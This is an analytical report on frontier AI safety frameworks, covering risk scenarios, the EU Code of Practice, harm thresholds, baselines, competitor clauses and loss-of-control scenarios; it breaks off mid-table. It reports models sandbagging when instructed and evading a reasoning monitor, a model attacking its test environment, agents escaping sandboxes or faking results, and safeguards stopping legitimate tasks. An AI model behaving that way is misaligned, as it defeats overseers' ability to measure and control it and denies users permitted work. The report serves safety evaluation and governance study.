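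Unlike a single developer, a regulator can compare companies. If two assume very different numbers of attackers for nearly the same scenario, it can ask why. It can also keep a dated copy of the full version, which would make it harder for a company to change an assumption quietly after seeing how its model performed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes. Changes to a scenario's assumptions raise the same problem. To do more than file the document, though, the regulator needs staff who understand microbiology and network security.

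Independent auditors are another possibility. Alaga and colleagues suggest that auditors could apply their rubric with access to confidential information and to the staff who do the work, and that companies should ideally publish the results. They propose that expert reviewers judge whether a framework would work if the company followed it, both when it is first drafted and whenever the framework changes. Implementation auditors would check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether the company follows it. Scenarios need expert review most, since a company can carry out every test in its framework and still have planned for the wrong attacker.

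Audits can easily become a formality. The company may choose and pay the auditor, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers already see payment by developers as limiting the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of safety frameworks, so one auditor's approval may mean much less than another's. An auditor's statement would be more useful if it named the items the auditor checked, the evidence it saw and any disagreements with the company.

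Anthropic does a more limited version of this by sharing its list with a government institute and an industry body. Other developers in the industry body can readily notice technical mistakes because they run similar tests, but they are less likely to object that a threshold is too lenient if their own is similar. The government institute does not have this conflict of interest. The public learns nothing from either group's review unless someone reports the conclusions.

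For the outage scenario, a company could publish almost the entire table. It would withhold the names of the steps and the content of the exercises, and say only that the attack has three steps, that their chances of success are 50%, 20% and 1%, and that the model raises the last to 5%. It would also name the auditor who had seen the withheld details and say whether the auditor thought 5% was a fair estimate. Readers could then check the multiplication, argue about the number of attempts and the cost, and later compare the predicted number of outages with the real one. They would have to take the 5% on trust, but they would know who had reviewed it.

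## How scenarios are used in testing, safeguards and release decisions

The most complete written procedure for acting on scenario descriptions is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts finished for the European Commission in July 2025. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its chairs assumed that five to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text.

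Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for these models until 2 August 2026. From that date, its powers include requesting information, seeking access to models and recalling them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate what will become normal practice outside Europe.

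### From a scenario to a decision

Every signatory starts with a list of risks, which must include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as any other systemic risk it identifies for its model. The table shows how the next steps apply to the billion-dollar payment outage from the earlier example.

| Step | What the Code asks of the developer | In the outage scenario |
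|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk | Five criminals, a payment company and an attack in three steps |
| Test the model (Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.2) | Draw out at least as much ability as the misuse actors in the scenario could | Exercises on a defended copy of the network, with the help that $200,000 would buy |
| Model the risk (Measure 3.3) | Work out the pathways to harm, building on the scenarios | The chance of completing each step, with and without the model |
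| Estimate it (Measure 3.4) | Give a probability and a severity, in numbers or words | 9.5% a year and $1 billion, or "unlikely" and "high" |
| Decide (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) | Compare the model with measurable tiers, add a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the model has reached the tier at which it could help keep the payment systems shut down |
| Report (Measures 7.2 and 7.3) | Give the EU AI Office the test results, the risk modelling and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards | 9.5% without safeguards and a lower figure with them |
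| Reassess (Measure 7.6) | Update the report when the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Payment companies change how they restore service |

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess the risk again. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months, even if none of those conditions occurs.

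Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be defined by capability, so a company could stop thinking about the scenario when it makes its decision. The company must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, which makes the scenario harder to ignore. For the outage, it has to explain why a model just below the tier could not give the criminals enough help. At least one tier must also be above the model's current level.

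### What counts as an appropriate scenario

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence, and its only standard for the number of scenarios and their level of detail is that they be "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and a scenario as one in which the risk "might materialise". A company could argue that the one-line scenario, in which criminals could use the model to cause a billion-dollar outage, meets both definitions.

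The glossary describes outsiders who might steal a model as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and plenty of existing attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. There is no similar description of the attackers in a scenario.

The looser wording is defensible, because a manipulation scenario needs different details from a cyber scenario and a fixed number would encourage companies to fill a quota. Appendix 3.2 also gives companies a reason to include detail, because testers can't match the misuse actors in a scenario that doesn't describe them.

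Appendix 2.2 creates the opposite incentive, to keep scenarios vague. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. It then needs no outside evaluators for that risk, and it may be able to skip the six-monthly update and the public summary. Suppose the older model's scenario is only that criminals could cause an outage. A new model that is good at disabling backup systems would give them a new way to do it, but the company could claim that the scenario hasn't changed. In the detailed version, the backup is the main obstacle, so the difference would be hard to miss.

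Appendix 2.2 also requires the new model to score no higher than the old one on general and risk-specific benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't raise the risk. The company must know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk.

In the statement accompanying the text, the chairs asked the AI Office to keep providing guidance on how to comply. They also wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Both would help with Measure 2.2, because someone has to judge whether a company's scenarios are detailed enough.

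### Testing as hard as the attacker would

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. In the outage scenario, testers have to match what five experienced criminals could get out of the model with $200,000 and six months. Typing in questions for an afternoon would show them little of this. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, about a sixth of the time the criminals have, so the testers would need to make up the difference with skill or computing power.

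Because the scenario assumes that the attacker faces no safeguards, testers also have to be careful about how they count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release on 3 September, describes a test of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge without which someone making a biological weapon could be held up. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, which is based on experts' answers. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. This is an upper limit, since Astra might have answered some of those questions incorrectly, but it is the safer figure to use for this scenario.

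A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows that OpenAI would probably miss it if Astra hid its abilities, as the company acknowledges, but not that Astra would do so without being told to. The problem mainly affects findings that a model has not reached a threshold, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

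### Which step to block

The steps in OpenAI's biological scenarios affect its choice of safeguards. The company wrote three scenarios for its High threshold, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to map the whole process of making a weapon. It tests its safeguards against that map. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help as things go wrong at different stages, so it worries more about a long series of harmful answers than about a single one. Its safeguards for general users are refusals, blocks and bans that make such a series hard to complete.

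That reasoning wouldn't work for a cyberattack that needs only one working exploit. OpenAI is also concerned that a user could divide a cyber operation into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products, so it assesses the risk of whole operations. For users it considers high risk, it has given its monitoring systems more context.

The scenario also determines how effective a safeguard has to be. In the earlier calculation, a developer that tolerated a 5% yearly risk of the outage had to deny attackers the model's help in about 61% of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

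The 91.5% refusal rate applies to single requests, but the criminals in the scenario have six months to keep trying. If refusals were the only safeguard and each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a group that tried 20 tricks would have about an 83% chance of getting the model's help at least once. OpenAI also screens conversations with classifiers and bans accounts. How much those measures lower the 83% depends largely on how soon they stop a persistent group.

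### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. A model can reach that threshold by exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The system card lists three catastrophic scenarios:

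- someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system
- an attack disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a major break-in to international financial systems has consequences costing billions of dollars

This is more specific than the 2025 framework, whose Critical-level entry mentions industrial systems but not self-spreading attacks or banks. For each scenario, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost an attacker would need. It also considers that the harm could begin with a malicious user or with an unauthorised action by the model.

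The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then intervened only for safety and to check its results. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

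Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI gave this result less weight because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw but succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws.

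The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra, which makes sense because it treats all such tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. It could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own specialists describe success against one browser and one operating system.

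None of these tests reproduces any of the three scenarios. The browser attack, for example, worked when the browser opened a particular file, whereas a self-spreading attack moves from machine to machine, usually without anyone opening anything. The tests show that Astra has an ability the scenarios require, but not how close an attacker with Astra would be to shutting down a power grid.

The restrictions addressed both ways the harm could begin. To limit misuse, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for such work and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. To limit unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's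 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

The rating also affected development, because OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra and paused internal work that didn't meet its new controls. It also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

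OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's leaders decided on the safeguards after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that had read a confidential report. The system card contains only a summary of that report, without details that might help attackers. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence for the threshold much better than the evidence for the residual risk, even though the release depended on the residual risk.

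### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons correspond to different scenarios. In the CB-1 scenario, people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. In the CB-2 scenario, a well-resourced team uses a model in place of the rare specialists who could design a new weapon.

According to *CB Threat Models*, an online digest of Anthropic's documents, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time.

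Whether a model has reached CB-2 is harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 remained below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then tested Mythos 5.1, a more advanced model, and in September again concluded that it was below CB-2.

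MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September decision, reports that Anthropic used both automated tests and evaluations run by people to find out whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. It notes that the decision depends heavily on the evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it identifies is an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May.

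Human evaluations suit this scenario because a multiple-choice test is a poor way to find out whether a team could do without its best specialist. But they are slow to repeat for every new model, and outsiders can't rerun them from a published summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company released the same model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic reused the chemical and biological protections it had developed for Opus 5, because it treats both models as having CB-1 capabilities.

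Anthropic also now gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Section 2*, from the same online digest, explains that the 2026 version of its policy emphasises an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. When a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous report. This approach gives the company more room for judgement and suits a case like Mythos 5, where a yes-or-no answer on CB-2 leaves out most of what Anthropic found.

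### Fitting the scenario to the decision

A company that already knows how its model performed could change the scenario until the model no longer meets the requirements. The company might require a more ambitious attack, or add an obstacle that nobody has tested the model against. The old procedure in Meta's framework had this weakness because it allowed new requirements after a model appeared to meet the existing ones.

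Anthropic's rewording of CB-2, which it calls a clarification, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a threshold has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the two versions. The old threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new one, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

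The old wording was vague, since even a search engine helps a team of experts. But a model that made such a team much faster without replacing any of its specialists could meet the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 in June comes close to describing such a model. The new wording had appeared by 28 May, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, so it was public before the decision on Mythos 5. It is unclear from the dates how much Anthropic already knew about Mythos 5 when it made the change.

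OpenAI's finding that Astra had not reached the Critical threshold for biology depends on four tests of how well a model makes predictions relevant to designing a new pathogen. The finding raises a similar question, but here there are numbers that help to answer it.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus's shell assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
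| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

The first test is old, but OpenAI introduced the other three, with provisional thresholds, in the same document as Astra's results. The company consulted 14 outside experts on those thresholds. It says it had begun to replace its old tests before it started testing Astra, but readers cannot verify this. The wide margins between Astra's scores and the three new thresholds are more reassuring, because small changes to the thresholds would not have changed the result.

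The choice of tests could still matter, because all four concern design, while OpenAI's specialists identified five bottlenecks for this scenario, including laboratory work and creative ideas for a weapon. Poor results on these tests show that a model is below the threshold only if every route to the threshold requires design skill and the tests measure that skill well.

Dated versions make some of this easier to check. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a company has revised its framework or its report on a model. A company must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but the Code sets no such gap for later revisions. The AI Office may also let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 working days after release, with a shorter report in the meantime that must justify accepting the risk but need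 not include the risk modelling. The AI Office might therefore see the scenario analysis only after people have started using the model.

Outside reviewers can check more than the dates if they are given enough information. OpenAI showed its biological scenarios to selected third parties for feedback and validation, whereas MCNAIR had to rely on what Anthropic had published. It is a good sign that OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, even though the finding weakened the case for OpenAI's own conclusion. The Code generally requires independent evaluators to test the model, but it does not require them to approve the scenario.

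Fixing every scenario before testing begins would prevent this kind of adjustment, but it would also stop developers from adding scenarios based on what they learn. OpenAI had good reason to add one after the break-in at Hugging Face. The new scenario tests whether a model will attack the systems around it instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the simulations in which it had to develop exploits, and Astra did not try in any of them.

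A reasonable rule would let a developer add scenarios at any time but apply a narrower threshold only to models it has not begun to test. Under that rule, Anthropic could have used the new CB-2 wording for Mythos 5 only if it had published the change before it began testing the model.

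## How much harm counts as intolerable, and compared with what

A developer that writes its scenarios before testing a model still has to decide how much harm it refuses to risk and what baseline to use when measuring the harm the model adds. Companies and governments differ widely on both, so the same model can need strong safeguards under one document and none under another.

### Deaths, dollars and single incidents

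The definitions below treat casualties and money as alternatives, so either is enough.

| Definition | People | Money | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*: "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*: "systemic risk" | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Yes |
| California's Senate Bill 53: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
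| UK National Risk Register: "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes, it classifies events |

OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with Senate Bill 53, which is why those two rows nearly match. But the law also counts serious injuries, while OpenAI's wording mentions only deaths. The British figures are the ones in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on thresholds. The Forum also cites the US emergency agency FEMA, which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption and gives no number. Meta and Google give no number either.

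Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a large hospital group's computers. Over the following week, 300 patients die, and the attack costs $4 billion. This counts as a catastrophe under Senate Bill 53 and OpenAI's governance framework but not on the British scale, and it falls far short of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

Small changes to the story change the results. If another 2,500 patients survived with grave injuries, the *Preparedness Framework* would include the attack, but the British scale would still exclude it. If the criminals instead attacked ten smaller hospital groups on ten different days, with 30 deaths and $400 million in costs each time, the total harm would be the same, but Senate Bill 53 would probably exclude the attacks because no single incident would reach 50 deaths or $1 billion. This exclusion is awkward for cyberattacks because the harm OpenAI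 describes at its High threshold is that existing kinds of attack become more numerous.

The definitions also weigh lives against money differently. Senate Bill 53 sets its thresholds at 50 people or $1 billion, which works out to $20 million per person. The lowest reading of the *Preparedness Framework* is 2,000 people or $200 billion, which is $100 million per person. Nobody has offered these figures as prices for a life, but they mean that OpenAI's definition sets a higher financial threshold relative to its threshold for harm to people.

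OpenAI explains that it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Halting development is a much heavier response than publishing a document, which is a large part of what Senate Bill 53 requires, so it can reasonably require a larger harm. But OpenAI's governance framework describes the *Preparedness Framework* as covering, among other things, practices that go beyond the law, even though the *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold for harm than the law does and so excludes harms that the law includes.

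Whether a risk is intolerable depends on how likely the harm is as well as how large. A 10% yearly chance of 60 deaths means six expected deaths a year, while a one-in-10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths means half a death. The *Preparedness Framework* counts only the 5,000 deaths as severe harm, although the other risk has twelve times as many expected deaths. People may have good reasons to fear the larger disaster more than the arithmetic suggests, for instance because it could overwhelm every hospital in a region. Still, none of the four definitions states how likely a harm has to be.

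### Slow harms and harms without a price

OpenAI and Meta also require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm still qualifies if nobody could repair it. The requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually and that people can at least partly undo, such as the harm from biased decisions about loans or jobs. That harm accumulates over years, and courts can order compensation for some of it. The requirement would probably also exclude job losses from automation and a slow decline of trust in the news.

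Election manipulation could pass the test of irreversibility, since nobody can easily rerun an election, but it fails the test of size because OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked abilities, it also said that many of the problems need solutions across society, and cited its support for bills in Florida and California on showing where AI-generated content comes from.

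The restriction to sudden or irreparable harm is defensible. Slow harms leave time to respond after release, and holding a model back is most valuable when a later response would be too late. But that time is useful only if somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the model. If public opinion shifts over several years, for example, researchers may never agree on how much chatbots contributed.

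The EU Code requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's governance framework covers influence operations and election interference, which the *Preparedness Framework* leaves out. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and estimates the severity and probability of each risk. It sets no tiers for manipulation and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, which is plausible because the harm from a persuasive message depends on who sends it, to whom and how often. But without tiers, outsiders can't tell what manipulation risk would make OpenAI hold a model back.

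Some companies choose to include social harms. METR lists persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination among the risks in NVIDIA's framework, and illegal discriminatory outcomes among those in Cohere's.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, defines intolerable risk much more broadly. The definition includes any risk that could severely damage people's safety, rights or finances, make society much less equal, or bring about "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from deliberate misuse, system failures, or a chain of events that nobody intended. The paper's eight categories of risk include toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

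In their November 2024 draft, the Berkeley researchers listed only malicious uses as intolerable. They widened the list after workshops and new drafts of the EU Code, because they had concluded that the most probable harms would come from the combined effect of many AI systems working in critical areas. They now argue that a company that focuses on advanced and sometimes futuristic misuse may neglect the hazards of systems already in use.

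They may well be right about where the harm will come from, but their definition is hard to turn into a threshold. A developer could count how many people a system wrongly refuses a loan, but can't count a change in values the same way, and people will disagree about whether the change is "unwelcome". The researchers would settle such questions through deliberation among many groups. They would also rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety than wait for better data. That advice is easier to follow for weapons, where nearly everyone agrees on what to prevent, than for social norms, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

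### Fixed and moving baselines

Whatever size of harm a developer chooses, it also needs a baseline for deciding how much of that harm to attribute to its model. A fixed baseline is the tools and knowledge available at a set date. A moving baseline is whatever is available when the developer assesses the model, usually including other AI models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none adds enough to cross a threshold.

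The billion-dollar outage from the earlier calculation shows how this happens. Each attack has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Suppose each new model makes success 25% more likely than its predecessor did, and the developer adds safeguards only if the increase is at least 50%. No model reaches that limit when compared with its predecessor. After eight models, the chance of success is about 0.6%, six times the original figure. With 20 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an outage has risen from 2% to about 11%. If the developer had compared each model with the original 0.1% instead, the second model would have crossed the limit, with an increase of 56%.

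Suppose a ninth model is exactly as capable as the eighth, which anyone can download. Measured against the fixed baseline, the ninth model still shows a sixfold increase and needs safeguards, although they would stop few attackers. The Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a baseline fixed at one date doesn't reflect. A moving baseline would correctly show that the ninth model adds almost nothing, but because someone released the eighth without safeguards. One careless company can therefore raise the baseline for everyone.

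A fixed baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total, while a moving one measures how much a single release would change that danger. A developer could publish both figures, which would make risk creep visible as it happened. Most developers choose one baseline or mix the two. The Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon entries below follow the Forum's June 2025 summary, and the Google entry follows METR's quotation from version 3.0 of Google's framework. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

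| Developer | Baseline | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | For High biological and chemical risk, the tools of 2021. For AI research, the company's own researchers and progress in 2024. For cyberattacks, "existing" bottlenecks, with no date | Mostly fixed |
| Anthropic (2025) | A 2023 baseline for the assessment before safeguards | Fixed |
| Google (version 3.0) | A world without generative AI, for CBRN weapons | AI excluded |
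| Meta (version 2) | Existing tools without general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes, but existing AI models included in uplift studies | Mixed |
| Microsoft (2025) | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Amazon (2025) | Other publicly available research and existing tools | Moving |

Google's baseline includes improvements in laboratory equipment and search engines over time but excludes AI, which prevents most risk creep without fixing the baseline at a past date. This baseline gets harder to test as AI spreads, because the comparison group has to work without tools that people use every day. The laboratory trial with 153 novices enforced this by blocking AI tools on participants' devices.

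Meta's position has changed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asked in its first version whether an outcome was achievable with existing tools "including other frontier models". That phrase is the Forum's interpretation and does not appear in the criterion itself. In version 1.1, Meta wrote only "existing tools and resources". The Forum's reading was reasonable, because a rival's model is an existing tool.

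Version 2 of Meta's framework instead counts an outcome as net new if nobody can achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta can no longer drop an attack from its list just because a rival's model already enables it. This change isn't in the document's list of key changes.

Yet the same document's glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Such a study could show that a new model adds nothing, even if it and its predecessors would all help a novice far more than a textbook would. Meta would then have used one baseline to list the outcome and another to clear the model. Its definition of frontier AI partly guards against this, because it covers any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta would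 therefore assess such a model even if it were no better than the last one. For that assessment to help, Meta's uplift studies would also have to include a group without AI.

OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether it has reached the High biological threshold. When judging whether the safeguards are good enough, its Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum described a similar combination of baselines at Anthropic in 2025. At both companies, competitors' models can affect how the company responds to a danger but not whether it considers its own model dangerous.

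### When a competitor does less

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

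The Frontier Model Forum's summary makes this clause sound stricter than it is, because it applies the words "rigorously confirm" to the effect on overall risk. OpenAI's text uses those words only for what the competitor has done. For the overall risk, which is much harder to establish, OpenAI's own assessment is enough.

Anthropic's 2025 clause, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, could take effect earlier, when a competitor was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to remain more careful than that competitor and to press for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It might also lower its security level for a model if models at least as capable were widely available and had not "demonstrably" caused or contributed to severe risks. Meta's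 version 2 has no clause about competitors.

The argument for such clauses is that safeguards do little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but still burden the companies that use them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment. A competitor that did neither could train the same model sooner and with about a sixth less computing. If only careful companies accept these burdens, less careful competitors may eventually build the most capable models.

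The strength of this argument depends on how many attackers can use the competitor's model. Suppose that in the outage example, half of the 20 yearly attempts come from groups already using a competitor's unprotected model, which raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The yearly chance of an outage is then about 5.8%. If a second developer removes the safeguards from an equally capable model and the remaining groups start using it, the chance rises to 9.5%. The second developer has added substantially to the risk, even though its model has no new capabilities. Its safeguards would have made no difference only if every group already had the competitor's model.

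Google's condition about models that have not demonstrably caused harm is weak for a similar reason. Even if the yearly chance of an outage were 9.5%, the first year would have about a 90% chance of passing without one, so a short record without harm is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Critics can also object on principle that a harm does not become tolerable just because a rival is already risking it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should identify risks that would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and another company's negligence does not mitigate a risk. If a 10% yearly chance of thousands of deaths is too high, it is still too high when someone else has caused most of that risk. Critics could even argue that a company should be more careful when the total risk is already over the limit.

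Defenders can answer that a company using these clauses accepts only that it can no longer prevent the harm by itself, not that the harm is tolerable. This is a fair answer where the overall risk stays the same, which OpenAI's first condition is meant to ensure. But the condition gives no figure for "meaningfully", so several companies could each conclude that their own increase in risk was too small to matter, and risk creep would return as they weakened their safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor does little to stop this, because a company that blocks 11% of dangerous requests meets it if the competitor blocks 10%.

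OpenAI may change its clause when it finishes rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 clause concerned how strong Anthropic's safeguards had to be when a competitor was less careful. Under the new condition, as Semafor describes it, whether Anthropic pauses at all depends on how close the competitor is, so even a close competitor with excellent safeguards would be reason enough to continue.

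The argument for the change is that if one of several equally advanced companies paused, it might give the others the lead without making anyone safer. But every company in that position can reason the same way. If three developers are level, none has a significant lead, so none would pause, even if all three believed their next model was too dangerous to build. The commitment would apply only when one company was well ahead, and not in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

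The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to match the industry's prevailing safety standards and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep a company from falling behind its peers, but the promise would weaken if the industry's standards declined. A legal minimum would avoid this problem because no company could gain an advantage over its domestic competitors by doing less. The Berkeley researchers discuss how governments could write thresholds into regulation, and they see the pledge that 27 countries and the EU made in Seoul as a sign that governments may be willing to challenge limits that companies set for themselves. A national law would still leave developers abroad free to do less, so companies would still have some reason to want an exception.

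## Scenarios for loss of control

The harm from weapons and cyberattacks can be measured in deaths and dollars, but scenarios for loss of control usually end before anyone has died or lost money. Meta's definition of loss of control requires that people have no feasible way to regain control and that the AI could have a significant effect on the world. That could be extremely dangerous, but the definition doesn't specify any injury or loss.

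The first difficulty for a developer describing a loss-of-control scenario is characterizing the actor. In a misuse scenario, the actor is a person or group, and police forces and historians know a good deal about what such people want. Many loss-of-control scenarios have no attacker, and the model itself does the damage. The developer then has to judge the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities. Propensities can change with the model's instructions, the difficulty of its task or the other models it works with.

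There is also little precedent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents are good evidence of how models behave, but much weaker evidence of how that behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. People who take the danger seriously don't agree on how the catastrophe would happen. When the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote about AI takeover in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a commenter asked what the mechanism would be and listed seven candidates, including a biological weapon, a sudden robot coup and people voluntarily giving AI systems everything they need.

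The usual rule of writing a scenario as if the developer had no safeguards causes a further problem for loss of control. In a biological weapons scenario, the developer can ask what a terrorist would do with an unmonitored model, but in a loss-of-control scenario, the failure of monitoring may be the event the developer is trying to describe.

### Meta stops at the failed control

Meta's second framework defines its outcomes for loss of control as failures of a control mechanism, which is a technical or organisational measure that lets people direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI. It currently covers two mechanisms, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. It does not describe the final harm that these failures could lead to.

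| Control that fails | Scenario | What Meta's harder tests look for |
|---|---|---|
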